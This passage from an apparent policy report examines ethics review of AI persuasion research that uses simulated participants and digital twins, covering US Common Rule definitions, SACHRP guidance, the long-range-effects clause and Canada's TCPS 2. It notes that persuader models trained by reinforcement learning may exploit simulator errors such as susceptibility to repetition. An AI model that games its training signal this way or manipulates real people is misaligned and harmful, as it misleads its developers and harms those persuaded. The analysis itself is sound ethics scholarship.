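| Plain target with belief structure in the prompt | 64.2 | 0.236 | 1st |

Repetition moved the plain targets surprisingly easily. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved a plain target from 0.027 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeating the claim moved it from the same starting point to 0.92. How far the plain targets moved also depended more on which side the persuader argued. On the claim that felons should regain the right to vote, the target with the belief structure in its prompt moved 0.92 towards the claim when the persuader supported it and did not move when the persuader opposed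 it.

These results show that the choice of simulated target can reverse the ranking of persuaders, so at least some of the rankings must be wrong for people. They are weaker evidence that the structured target responds as people do. Moore and colleagues never tried the repeating persuader on volunteers, and they assume that repetition alone does not persuade. The structured target probably resists repetition by design, because its update rule gives little weight to a claim without a logical, emotional or authoritative appeal. A language model assigned the human-likeness scores, and it rated the structured target slightly higher than the human participants.

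Moore and colleagues also compared the targets with real outcomes, using a survey of 76 people about one claim and several related beliefs. They gave each simulated target starting beliefs similar to a real person's, then measured how far its final beliefs differed from those of people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the structured target and 0.145 for both plain ones. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result because the differences are so small. The structured target may behave more plausibly during a conversation without predicting a person's final beliefs much better.

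### Testing trained persuaders on people

A persuader model trained on plain targets could learn to rely on repetition, which sways those targets. It would then score well in simulation but might bore real people. Testing it on a second language model might not reveal the problem, because repetition might sway that model too. PROBE-RPO's success against models it had not trained on is therefore limited evidence that it would work on people.

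Optimisation also makes the selection formula less reliable. The formula describes a choice among existing messages, with errors that are as likely to favour one message as another. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score, including the simulator's errors, so the correlation measured on ordinary messages may not hold for the messages a trained model produces. Moore and colleagues give a similar warning about using simulated targets to optimise persuasion. A more accurate simulation would improve the research, but they acknowledge that it could also help someone develop more effective manipulation, and they recommend safeguards such as limits on the persuader's strategies.

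The most direct test would be to train a persuader model only on simulated participants, then randomly assign volunteers to talk either to that model or to the same model before training. Moore and colleagues leave for future work whether such persuaders transfer to people. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Cheng and You tested theirs on people. Baidu's insurance seller comes closer, but its new speech technology may explain some or all of its extra sales. The case shows that a company may consider simulated customers useful enough to build a product with, whether or not researchers have established that they resemble real ones.

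Researchers who want to draw conclusions about people need stronger evidence than that. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to get it. In the heuristic approach, researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then rely on it in a similar one. This can help them explore ideas, but it cannot rule out systematic errors in the new setting. In statistical calibration, researchers collect some human answers in the setting they are studying and use them to correct a larger set of simulated answers.

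Suppose 200 real retirees and their simulated counterparts read the same message, and 15% of the real ones but 40% of the simulated ones say they would move their savings. The simplest version of calibration subtracts the 25-point difference from the result for another 10,000 simulated retirees. This removes the simulation's average error if the 200 people are a random sample of the same population. If the simulated answers also track the real ones closely, the combined estimate is more precise than one from the 200 people alone.

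Calibration requires human participants, but a firm developing influence techniques may have no reason to recruit any. A scientist has to know whether the true figure is 15% or 40%, while the firm only needs a message that works better than its current one. After sending the message to customers, the firm can use its sales figures to see whether it worked.

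## Who counts as a human subject under US rules

The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, defines who counts as a subject. The 200 real retirees who help calibrate a simulation are subjects, so the researchers need either a review board's approval or an exemption. The simulated retirees are not subjects, and neither are the customers on whom a firm later uses the chatbot. The people whose data shaped the simulation may be, depending on how the researchers got the data and whether they can tell whose it is.

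### Which research the rule binds

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. Researchers have had to follow the new version since January 2019. Other agencies have since joined, including AmeriCorps (2024), the national service agency, which applied the rule to all research with human subjects that it conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

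A university that does federally supported research on human subjects gives the government a written assurance that it will comply with the federal rule. A study cannot start until a review board has approved it, unless the study is exempt. Privately funded research can fall outside the rule.

The rule covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The university team in the pension case wants to publish what it learns about persuading retirees, so its work meets this definition. A firm that tunes a chatbot only to sell more of its own funds could argue that it is not seeking generalizable knowledge.

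The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS but cannot bind it, has addressed the argument that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm is not research. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the committee accepts that argument only if the algorithm will never be applied beyond its original data. It considers a tool meant for a wider community more like a new diagnostic test and thinks the tool should get the same oversight. By that reasoning, tuning a chatbot for public use is research, but the Common Rule applies only if the research also has a human subject.

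The rule does not count journalism or biography as research when they focus on the specific people they describe. It also excludes authorised operations in support of intelligence, defence and other national security missions, and each agency determines which of its activities qualify. A military unit that tested propaganda on real people during such an operation might therefore not need a review board's approval.

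### The definition, phrase by phrase

HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) contains the official wording, which had not changed by April 2026. There are two ways to become a human subject. In one, a researcher obtains information through "intervention or interaction" with a person and then uses or studies it. In the other, the researcher may never meet the person, but obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information" about them. (The definition also covers biological samples, which don't matter here.)

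A human subject must be a living individual, so neither an invented bus driver nor a dead person qualifies. A team could build a digital twin of a dead politician from private letters without making the politician a subject, although the letters might contain private information about people who are still alive.

Intervention includes both physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Manipulation here only means changing something, so showing half the volunteers a different pension leaflet would count. Interaction means communication or personal contact between researcher and subject, including interviews and surveys. A volunteer who talks to the research team's chatbot is a subject under either definition.

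The Common Rule's definition of intervention can matter beyond ethics review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted it in March 2026. According to SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026), researchers must now register more NIH-funded studies and report their results. This change would not bring a study with only simulated participants into a public registry, because the study does not intervene on any human subject.

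Private information includes behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It also includes information that someone gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a medical record. Private information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. The same survey answers can therefore be identifiable to the office that holds the list of names but not to a team that receives only the answers.

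Digital twins are hard to judge by this test because they use so much detail about each person. In principle, 33 independent yes-or-no questions, each splitting the population in half, are enough to give everyone on Earth a different set of answers, since 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion. Real survey answers overlap much more than this, but the 175 answers behind one of the twins built by Garzón and colleagues are still very probably unique to one respondent. To identify that respondent, someone would also need another source that connects some of those answers to a name. Such a source becomes easier to find as more of people's lives goes online.

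The rule's drafters expected this problem and required federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years. SACHRP wrote in 2022 that a re-examination was overdue.

"Generates" is a recent addition to the rule. In the older version, as HHS (2014) printed it, a researcher had to obtain the information. SACHRP reads the new word as an acknowledgement that combining datasets can identify people even if no single dataset does. Suppose a team has an anonymous savings survey that lists each person's birth date and postcode. If the team identifies the respondents by matching the survey to a voter list, it has generated identifiable private information.

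### What SACHRP made of "about whom"

The information must also be about the person. A researcher who asks an office manager how many printers the company owns has interacted with the manager but learned nothing about her, so boards generally don't treat her as a subject.

AI research makes these words harder to apply. SACHRP considered a researcher who collects photographs of faces from websites to study human faces in general. The photographs show particular people, but the researcher has no interest in any of them, so it is unclear whether the photographs are "about" those people. If they are not, a developer could train a model on any amount of personal data and say that none of it was about anyone.

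The committee gave two answers within three months. In the July 2022 document, which HHS published, it said the individuals should be considered human subjects because the information in question was already assumed to be identifiable and private. In the October document, it argued more fully that AI had not created the difficulty, since laboratories also collect samples from individuals to establish the normal range for a blood test, without being interested in any one of them. SACHRP concluded that the rule was never meant to require a separate decision on whether identifiable private information is about someone, and that adding one would burden the process for no good reason.

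Under SACHRP's reading, a digital-twin team that holds identifiable interviews cannot easily escape the rule by saying that it is studying retirees in general, not Mrs Alvarez. However, this reading gives the words little effect in such cases, and a board is free to disagree with it.

### How a study is found to have no human subjects

A determination of "not human subjects research" means that a project is outside the Common Rule because nobody in it meets the definition of a human subject. Exempt research, by contrast, does have human subjects but fits one of the low-risk categories listed in the rule, such as certain reuses of existing data.

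Agency heads make the final judgment about what the rule covers, but universities make the everyday decisions under their own procedures. The University of Washington, for example, gives researchers a worksheet for checking whether a project needs review. At many universities, review board office staff can make the decision without a board meeting.

A team that uses only simulated participants can complete such a procedure honestly and quickly. It interacts with nobody and has no private records, so it has no human subjects. The chatbot's purpose is not part of the definition, and a team that is confident it has no subjects may never contact the board.

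SACHRP saw little "wiggle room" here for boards. It thought a better question was whether the current definitions let boards protect people adequately, and it said that much AI research complies with the rules but may not be protective enough. It also wrote that AI research can harm people who are not subjects, for instance through profiling.

The rule may soon cover less research, because HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision that would clarify terms and widen the exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities". The statement does not mention simulated participants.

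### Five ways to build the retirees

Suppose the team in the pension case is at an American university with a federal grant. Whether the simulated stage involves human subjects depends on what the simulated retirees are based on.

| Source of the simulated retirees | Are the real people human subjects? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented profiles | No | There is no living individual |
| Posts on a public forum | Usually not | The information is not private |
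| Interviews by the team | Yes | The team interacts with them |
| Transcripts from another team's interviews | It depends | The team may or may not be able to tell who spoke |
| Public facts about named people, used without asking | Unclear | A prediction may or may not be private information |

The invented profiles are clearly not human subjects. A language model learned to imitate retirees by training on text that real people wrote, but the team did not interact with those people or receive identifiable records about them.

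Public posts are also mostly outside the definition, even when the posters use their own names. The real executives' public communications used to build the simulated chief executives mentioned earlier would be an example. Posts in a members-only group for people in debt are harder to classify, because members might reasonably expect outsiders not to read them. Posters would also become subjects if the team wrote to ask them what they meant.

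SACHRP doubted that the line between public and private still makes ethical sense. People now have to share information that used to be private to take part in ordinary life online, and they may not expect a researcher to collect it. For example, a retiree who asks on a public forum whether to trust a financial adviser probably doesn't expect someone to use her post to simulate her and practise selling to the simulation.

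A team that conducts its own interviews has human subjects, even if it later experiments only on AI twins of the interviewees, because the definition covers using information as well as obtaining it. Unless the study is exempt or the board waives consent, the team has to explain the purpose, procedures and risks to the interviewees. An honest explanation would include the twin. For example, if the team plans to ask people about their finances, then build a copy of each person and have a chatbot argue with it several thousand times, the explanation would cover the copy and the arguments as well as the questions.

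The twin also creates a risk that an ordinary transcript does not. Someone who obtained the twin could practice a sales pitch on it until the pitch worked, then call the interviewee. A board can consider this a risk to the interviewee's confidentiality without weighing how the published chatbot might affect strangers.

If another team did the interviews, whether reusing them counts as human subjects research depends largely on what that team removed before sharing them. A two-hour life story may name a town, an employer and three children, so removing only the speaker's name would not make the transcript anonymous. Reusing such a transcript would be human subjects research, although it might qualify for an exemption.

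One route is broad consent, which the 2017 revision introduced. According to the Congressional Research Service, participants agree in advance to a general description of the kinds of research that may use their information and who might do it. A board then makes a limited check that the new study fits that description. Two boards could disagree about whether "research on retirement decisions" includes building a persuader.

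Reusing data falls outside the rule and needs no new consent if the identifying details have been properly removed. Consent forms must now tell people whether their data may be reused this way, but SACHRP criticised that requirement for implying that removing identifiers is more reliable than it is. Researchers can sometimes identify people by combining the data with another source.

People who count as human subjects may still not be asked for consent. A board may waive consent if the risk to subjects is minimal, the waiver does not harm their rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. SACHRP expected most AI research on existing data to get a waiver. A waiver makes sense for a million old records, but it is harder to justify for 40 named people with public email addresses, because the team could write to them.

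### Does predicting a belief generate private information?

The remaining case is a simulated twin of a named person who never agreed to it. Suppose the team gives a language model a retired teacher's public blog about gardening and travel, then asks how much she has saved, whether she trusts banks, and whether a deadline would rush her into a decision. The blog is public, but the answers concern things she has never published, and the team stores them under her name.

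The argument for calling her a human subject rests on the word "generates". The team has produced information about the finances and weaknesses of a known person. If a bank employee had leaked the same facts, nobody would doubt that they were private. SACHRP expressed a similar worry, noting that one goal of AI is to infer things people have not disclosed about themselves. It asked whether researchers could now create "virtual subjects" and study them free of regulation, although the result hardly differed from research on identifiable data.

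The committee approved that passage about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was considering inferences from large datasets, but its question applies at least as well to a chatbot talking with a simulated teacher.

One objection is that a prediction is only a guess. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested predicted individuals poorly even when given hundreds of each person's own answers, and a twin made from a gardening blog would presumably do worse. Its output may reflect retired teachers in general more than this particular one.

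This objection weakens the claim that the team has discovered her beliefs, but the output may still be information about her. A medical record with a wrong diagnosis is still private. A false note that she is easily rushed could also hurt her if a salesman read it, perhaps as much as a true one.

A better objection comes from the definition of private information, which describes behaviour that someone observed or recorded and information that the individual provided. Nobody observed the prediction, and the teacher did not provide it. However, the definition only lists what private information "includes", so other kinds may exist. SACHRP's explanation that "generates" was added because merged datasets can reveal who someone is also gives limited support for applying the word to the prediction. Merging datasets attaches a name to private facts that were already in the data, whereas here the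 name was known and the model supplied the facts.

If every prediction about a named person generated private information, a political scientist who forecast how a senator would vote might need a review board's approval. A narrower standard would avoid this by covering only predictions about matters that the person would reasonably expect to keep private, such as a teacher's savings but not a senator's vote.

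This narrower argument is a reasonable reading of the text, but not the only one, and a board could accept or reject it. Under the Common Rule, agencies are supposed to assess which analytic techniques researchers should treat as generating identifiable private information, and to publish a list after public comment. Adding digital twins of named people to that list would make the twins' regulatory status much clearer.

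Even then, the team could easily avoid the protection. Before asking the model anything, it could remove the teacher's name and anything else that pointed to her from the profile, and still have everything it needed to tune the chatbot. The argument therefore matters most when researchers want to know about a particular person, and least when they only need simulated people to test the chatbot on.

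### Synthetic patient data

Hospitals faced a similar problem before language models could convincingly imitate survey respondents. Medical researchers need patient records, which are private, so some institutions produce artificial records with the same statistical patterns. Washington University in St. Louis has offered its researchers such data since 2018, through a platform from the company MDClone. The university does not classify using the data as human subject research, on the grounds that they contain no protected health information. Researchers still need a review board's approval to use the original records.

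Foraker, Yu and colleagues describe the platform in *Spot the difference* (2020). It selects the patients who match a researcher's query, builds statistical models from groups of similar patients, and draws a new set of patients from those models. No artificial patient corresponds to a real one. The team, which included MDClone employees, ran three analyses on injured children, sepsis and chlamydia rates, using both real and artificial data. They reached the same conclusions with both each time.

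Synthetic data's practical appeal is that it makes research faster. In Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data*, the researchers say the data have opened up new possibilities because they don't need a review board's approval for each new study. Foraker and colleagues also list lighter regulatory oversight as an advantage.

The university's reason is incomplete. Protected health information is a term from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, whereas the Common Rule's test is whether a researcher handles identifiable private information about a living person. Artificial records often contain neither kind of information, but whether they meet the Common Rule's test depends on how well the software hides the people in the original data. MDClone's platform leaves out unusual patients for this reason. Among the injured children,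 the longest stay in intensive care was 73 days in the real data and 34 in the artificial data. Leaving out the child who stayed 73 days protects that child's privacy but also excludes the case from the research.

The University of Washington, a different institution in Seattle, has moved in the opposite direction under the same federal definition. In August 2025 it announced a broader interpretation of "human subject", because AI systems may be able to re-identify people in data that once seemed anonymous. Some AI research on de-identified data now needs review there when it did not before. The accompanying guidance covers only studies led by the medical school that enrol its patients or use its data.

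The case for skipping review of artificial patients applies to invented retirees, who also correspond to no real person, but not to digital twins. Foraker and colleagues' privacy argument depends on artificial individuals not matching real ones, and a digital twin is useful only to the extent that it matches someone.

SACHRP's deeper objection applies to both. Removing all identifying details protects individuals, but a finding can still be used against the group they belong to. A chatbot tuned on anonymous data from retirees can be just as effective at manipulating real retirees, and most boards would regard that as a long-range effect they are not allowed to consider.

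### Could a simulated participant be owed protection?

The argument for protecting simulated participants starts from the idea that suffering matters regardless of what the sufferer is made of. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a language model can suffer. A persuasion study might simulate fear or grief in thousands of participants, so even a small chance that they feel some of it could justify easy precautions, such as leaving out distress that the study does not need.

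Sceptics reply that a model writes "I'm frightened" because a researcher told it to write what a frightened person would, and that a novelist's characters say such things without feeling anything. It is also unclear whom the precautions would protect, since one model may play all several hundred retirees, each of whom consists of a prompt and some replies. If anything there has welfare, it might be the model rather than the characters, and playing a frightened retiree might be no worse for the model than playing a cheerful one. Precautions that made simulation harder could also push researchers back towards distressing real people.

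The Common Rule does not settle which of these views is right. It protects "living individuals" but does not define "living" or "individual", and it contains no test based on the capacity to suffer. In practice, boards take the phrase to mean human beings. This excludes software but does not imply that software cannot be harmed. A worried researcher could ask a board for advice, but the board's criteria concern risks to human subjects, and the study would have no human subjects.

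## Why US review boards set aside later uses of research

If the team in the pension case tried its chatbot on 50 volunteers before publishing, a review board would have to approve the study unless it was exempt, because the volunteers would be human subjects. The board could ask how the team would recruit them, what the chatbot could tell them, and whether anyone might move real money. It probably wouldn't ask what a fund seller might do with the chatbot afterwards, because the Common Rule discourages boards from counting that as a risk.

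### The long-range-effects clause

Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board may approve a study only if the risks to subjects are reasonable compared with the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that may result. The board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The regulation's only example of such an effect is the possible effect of research on public policy.

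This wording remains in force. Each agency that adopted the Common Rule publishes its own copy in the federal regulations. The Justice Department's copy in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (current to 14 July 2026) matches the HHS version that East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* reproduced in 2021.

Under the clause, a board must leave out later harms but can still count later benefits. Elisa Hurley, then executive director of the research ethics association PRIM&R, pointed this out in *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022). She argued that the most serious risks of AI research fall on people affected by the AI's later use, such as patients who miss out on extra care because an algorithm is biased. In the pension case, the board can count the chance that a government will use the findings to help people save, but not the chance that a firm will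 use them to sell unsuitable funds.

Consent forms have the same imbalance. In *Growing Ethical Concerns on Group Harm in 'Data-Centric' Research* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Carolyn Chapman, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, says the forms must describe benefits to other people but only have to describe risks to the subjects. The form given to the 50 volunteers could therefore describe how their participation may help future retirees without describing how it may harm those retirees.

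However, the clause is weaker than a ban. The regulation uses "shall" for the findings a board must make, but only "should not" for considering long-range effects. The clause also concerns what a board counts as a research risk, so a member can still suggest that the team keep the chatbot private. If the team refused, the board would have little basis for withholding approval.

### Where the clause came from

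The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* prints successive versions of the approval criteria. The 1974 criteria required boards to compare the risks to the subject with the benefits to the subject and the importance of the knowledge, but did not mention later use. An August 1979 proposal would have had boards ignore all "possible effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The final rule, in January 1981, added "long-range" and the example about public policy, and the 1991 Common Rule kept this version almost unchanged.

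The idea that review boards should set aside later uses of research came from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which also wrote *The Belmont Report*. Its members argued at length over whether boards should weigh harm from a study's results, as did people at some universities, including the University of California, Berkeley. The commission recommended that they not do so in its 1978 report on review boards, *Report and Recommendations*. Bradford Gray, a sociologist on its staff, wrote two years later that the issue remained very troublesome and that people would probably keep debating it.

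This recommendation seems to conflict with *The Belmont Report*, in which the commission wrote that society must recognise the longer-term risks of new knowledge. The two are compatible if the commission thought somebody other than review boards should weigh those risks, although the clause does not assign that job to anyone.

The example about public policy suggests that the drafters wanted to keep board members from rejecting research because of its possible effects on policy. Without the clause, a member who opposed welfare cuts could vote against a study because its results might support the cuts, even if participants only had to fill in a questionnaire. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who has studied review boards, presumes that the regulators did not want social risks to impede science.

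The drafters probably did not have a downloadable chatbot in mind. The regulation also does not define "long-range", which leaves some room for argument. If a firm could use the chatbot within a week of its release, a board member might reasonably call the harm short-range, an argument the 1979 wording would have ruled out.

### What boards do in practice

Many boards consider social consequences anyway. The best evidence is Klitzman's *How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks* (2013). He interviewed leaders from 34 of the 60 boards he contacted, along with 12 other members and administrators. The interviewees struggled to assess social risks. They differed in whether they considered these risks, how much weight they gave them, and how they balanced them against the risks and benefits to individuals. Some also wondered how much responsibility a board has for wider health inequities.

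The clause excludes certain effects, whoever suffers them, so it should make no difference whether a future customer once took part in the study. One difficulty was that harm to a group also harms the individuals in it. The 50 volunteers in the pension case are retired people with savings, so a firm might later use the chatbot on some of them. A board could describe this as a risk to its own subjects and feel entitled to consider it.

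Interviews show how board members describe their decisions, but they cannot show how often a board changed or blocked a study because of its social risks. *Dealing With the Long-Term Social Implications of Research* (2011), an article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, describes boards that often consider social implications despite the regulations and sometimes delay research significantly or prevent it. The article recommends giving such questions to a national advisory group.

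Other boards notice a problem but do little about it. Maya Sabatello, a professor at Columbia, told Kusterbeck that members with concerns about group harm often feel powerless to make researchers act. They tend to ask for more text in the consent form instead. In the pension case, the added text would inform the volunteers, but the firm's customers would never see it.

The outcome of a review can therefore depend on which board conducts it. One board might approve the chatbot trial without mentioning customers, another might add a paragraph to the consent form, and a third might delay the study for months.

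### SACHRP's recommendations on non-subjects

In September 2021, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, held a workshop on people whom research puts at risk without making them subjects. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) describes a professor who wrote to 200 restaurants, falsely claiming that a diner had suffered severe food poisoning there, to see how the managers would respond. A chef or waiter could have lost their job because of the letters. According to the workshop's agenda, no regulation requires anyone to protect such people. Even so, the organisers excluded from the workshop people whose risks come from the knowledge gained, such as the firm's customers.

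Six months later, SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommended that boards identify and try to minimise risks to non-subjects, including people who are likely, but not certain, to be exposed. The committee thought boards had a particular responsibility to those who do not know about a risk and cannot protect themselves from it.

The regulations gave SACHRP's position limited support. They require boards to have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", but the approval criteria mention only subjects. SACHRP pointed out that nothing in the regulations forbids boards from considering other people. It also noted that, from 1975, the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren of men in the Tuskegee study. These relatives had probably caught syphilis as a result of the study, though none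 had been research subjects.

To keep the new responsibility manageable, SACHRP proposed that boards assess a risk to non-subjects on four dimensions:

- Probability is how likely the harm is.
- Magnitude is how extensive, severe or intense the harm would be.
- Foreseeability is whether anyone could reasonably predict the harm, for instance from experience with similar research.
- Causal proximity is how directly the harm follows from the research, as opposed to depending on a chain of later events.

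Boards should consider only risks that are more than minimal, meaning greater than the ordinary risks of daily life. They should also consult other bodies with more relevant expertise, as many already do with radiation safety committees.

SACHRP used causal proximity to reconcile its recommendations with the long-range-effects clause. It imagined a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The results could stigmatise the families of young offenders, and SACHRP thought a board should consider this because it would be a direct effect of the research. The results could also lead a government to put such families under surveillance, but SACHRP thought a board should leave this out because it was speculative and depended on other events.

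The recommendations could change how boards review some persuasion studies. If the pension team asked its volunteers to forward the chatbot's messages to friends, the study itself would expose those friends to a risk even though they were not subjects. A board following SACHRP could ask the team to stop the forwarding or make sure the messages were accurate.

But SACHRP acknowledged that research on data that cannot be traced to individuals stays outside review, even though its published conclusions can harm groups and communities. It called preventing this harm a shared responsibility of sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors, among others. If the pension team used only simulated retirees and no volunteers, the firm's customers would have to rely on those parties for protection.

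SACHRP will not be developing these recommendations further. HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page states that the committee was terminated on 31 March 2025.

### The four dimensions in the pension case

The pension team might publish only a paper describing its method and results, or it might also release the chatbot. The table shows how SACHRP's dimensions apply to the firm's customers in each case.

| Dimension | Paper only | Paper and released chatbot |
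|---|---|---|
| Probability | Lower, because a firm would have to rebuild the chatbot | Higher, because a firm could download it |
| Magnitude | The same for each customer harmed, but probably fewer of them | Potentially large, because many firms could use it at once |
| Foreseeability | Foreseeable in general terms | Foreseeable in some detail |
| Causal proximity | Remote | Closer, but probably still remote |

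The probability depends on whether the chatbot works on people, and there is little evidence on whether persuader models trained in simulation do. The volunteer trial would help answer this, but the board has to decide before it takes place. The board could approve the trial and ask the team to report back before releasing anything. The difference between the two columns also depends on how much the paper contains. If it includes the training code and all the prompts, a competent firm could rebuild the chatbot without much trouble.

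Magnitude is harder to judge. Suppose the firm has 100,000 customers, the chatbot gets 1,250 more of them to move their savings than an ordinary sales message would, and one in ten of those 1,250 loses €5,000 as a result. The total loss is €625,000, but the average is €6.25 per customer, and each customer's chance of losing €5,000 is one in 800. A board might call the risk minimal if it considered one customer at a time, since people meet salespeople in daily life anyway, but probably not if it counted everyone affected. SACHRP's threshold does not settle which approach is right, although its definition of magnitude includes the extent of the harm.

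Foreseeability is the easiest dimension to apply. Baidu has already used a sales model developed on simulated customers to sell insurance to real ones, so a board could easily predict that a fund seller might do something similar.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on how directly the research leads to the harm. If the researchers release only a paper, someone at the firm has to read it, build simulated retirees, train a chatbot and decide to use it. This is clearly an application of knowledge, and both the clause and SACHRP's recommendations would exclude it.

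The released chatbot is a harder case. Under the clause, boards set aside the effects of "applying knowledge", but a firm running the team's product may have learned nothing about persuasion, which is one argument for considering the chatbot's effects. SACHRP also said boards should consider the direct effects of disseminating results. But its examples, such as stigma and loss of privacy, are harms that publication can cause by itself, while releasing the chatbot harms customers only if a firm chooses to use it.

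SACHRP's examples conflict on whether another person's choice makes a harm remote. If a study participant infects a relative, and the relative then has a rare reaction to a treatment that a doctor chose, SACHRP considers the infection a proximate harm and the reaction a remote one. That suggests any harm resulting from the firm's decision would also be remote. But SACHRP also discusses people in HIV prevention trials who overestimate their protection and take more sexual risks. It allows boards to consider the danger to their partners, although that danger depends on the participants' choices.

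The difference may be that the trial encourages the participants' mistake, while the pension team does nothing to encourage the firm. SACHRP also wrote that a harm is remote if it depends on a chain of events, even if it is foreseeable. Most boards applying its recommendations would probably leave the customers out in both cases, even though the released chatbot is plainly more dangerous.

### Arguments for and against the exclusion

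One argument for the clause is that it protects academic freedom. Almost any finding about how people make decisions could help someone mislead them, so a board allowed to weigh later misuse could find a reason to block almost any psychology study. Board members might also object most to conclusions they disliked. *Environmental health and justice and the right to research* (2015) criticizes a board in Alaska that questioned the scientific value of a study of chemicals in breast milk involving Alaska Native communities. The article argues that the board overstepped its mandate and prevented the communities from investigating a question that mattered to them.

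That case is an imperfect example, since boards are supposed to consider the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, but it shows that protecting a group can mean overruling it. One reply is that boards can ask for safeguards without refusing approval. Sara Meeder, who directs human research protections at Maimonides Medical Center in New York, told Kusterbeck that boards should help researchers find ways to reduce group harm. In the pension case, a board could let the team publish every conclusion and ask it to withhold only the chatbot. This would interfere much less with academic freedom than blocking the study, but it would make the results harder for other researchers to check.

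Boards may also lack the knowledge to judge later uses. The American Association of University Professors has pointed out that boards developed mainly out of concern about clinical and biomedical research. A typical board may know a great deal about consent but very little about how investment firms find customers. *Beyond Research Ethics* (2019) notes that members rely on what they already know, which may not cover the relevant aspects of a study. It also warns that focusing on individual participants can hide larger ethical issues.

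SACHRP answered that boards can consult people who know more. This works well for radiation, because many institutions already have a radiation safety committee. SACHRP also mentioned biosafety committees, occupational health services and community advisory boards. None of these specialises in persuasion or consumer fraud, so a board worried about the pension chatbot might have nobody suitable to ask.

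The regulation lets boards count a study's later benefits, even though predictions about them are speculative. This weakens a related objection, that predictions about later use are mere speculation. If a board can assume that a ministry will read the pension paper and use it well, it is hard to see why the board must ignore the firm that might use it badly.

A better defence of this imbalance is that wrongly counting a harm could be the worse mistake. A board that counts a benefit that never materialises may approve a study of little value, but the volunteers have at least agreed to take part. Counting a harm that never materialises may stop useful research altogether, and this could become very common because nearly every study has some imaginable misuse. The defence is persuasive for a study whose misuse is hard to picture, but weaker for a chatbot that a sales department could use straight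 away on customers who have not agreed to anything.

The remaining argument is about workload and "mission creep", the gradual expansion of what boards do. SACHRP acknowledged that some boards already deal with financial conflicts of interest, health privacy rules and ethics training, and that extra duties can distract them from protecting subjects. But it said these concerns do not justify ignoring risks to everyone else, and offered its thresholds as a way to limit the work. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* (2024), an article about portable brain scanners, goes much further and argues that boards should expand their remit to include a technology's impact on society.

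No consensus has emerged on whether the Common Rule needs revising to deal with group harm. The *American Journal of Bioethics* printed 15 commentaries on an article by Chapman and her co-authors that asked this question. The title of their March reply, *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), refers to clear solutions.

Having boards examine later uses could backfire for research on simulated participants. Unless the definition of a human subject also changed, the pension team would face questions about those uses only if it recruited volunteers. It could avoid them by testing the chatbot on simulated retirees alone and releasing it without a trial, which would make customers the first real people to talk to it.

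## Research ethics rules outside the United States

An American team that tests its chatbot only on simulated retirees can avoid a review board's questions about later use. A team elsewhere may not be able to, depending on whether studies without human participants need review there and whether reviewers may consider what happens afterwards. Canada's policy resembles the Common Rule on which studies need review, but gives boards more freedom to consider later effects. Applicants for the European Union's main research grants have to answer questions about any AI system their project develops, including some about misuse, whether or not people take part.

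### Canada's Tri-Council policy

Canada's three federal research funding agencies share one ethics policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement. The current *TCPS 2* (Panel on Research Ethics, 2022) requires a research ethics board to approve research with living human participants before it begins. It defines participants as people whose data, or whose responses to a researcher's questions or interventions, are "relevant to answering the research question(s)".

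A study that uses only invented retirees does not need review, because an invented retiree is not a living person. The policy's chapter on scope does not mention simulated participants, and someone could try to stretch the definition of a participant to cover the people whose text the language model learned from. That text is arguably their data and arguably relevant to the research question. Most boards would probably reject this reading, since it would make millions of strangers participants in every study that used a language model. The policy also exempts research that relies only on public information about people who have no reasonable expectation of privacy.

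The Canadian and American rules differ more over digital twins. Suppose another team interviewed retirees and shares the transcripts with every identifying detail removed. Using them generally falls outside the Common Rule. Canada exempts only the reuse of anonymous information, which the Panel on Research Ethics' *Is Research Ethics Board (REB) review required?* defines as information that never had identifiers. The transcripts once had identifiers, so a Canadian team would need a board's approval to build twins from them.

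Canadian researchers who are unsure whether a study is exempt from review must ask their research ethics board, which makes the final decision. A team that uses only invented profiles may feel sure its study is exempt and so never ask the board.

The chapter has no equivalent of the American instruction to set aside the long-range effects of later use. It defines risk by how serious a harm is and how likely it is, "whether to participants or to third parties". One of its examples is a study of how common sexually transmitted infections are in a neighbourhood. A high figure could stigmatise the neighbourhood and its residents, including those who took no part, and the policy requires researchers and boards to consider those non-participants too.

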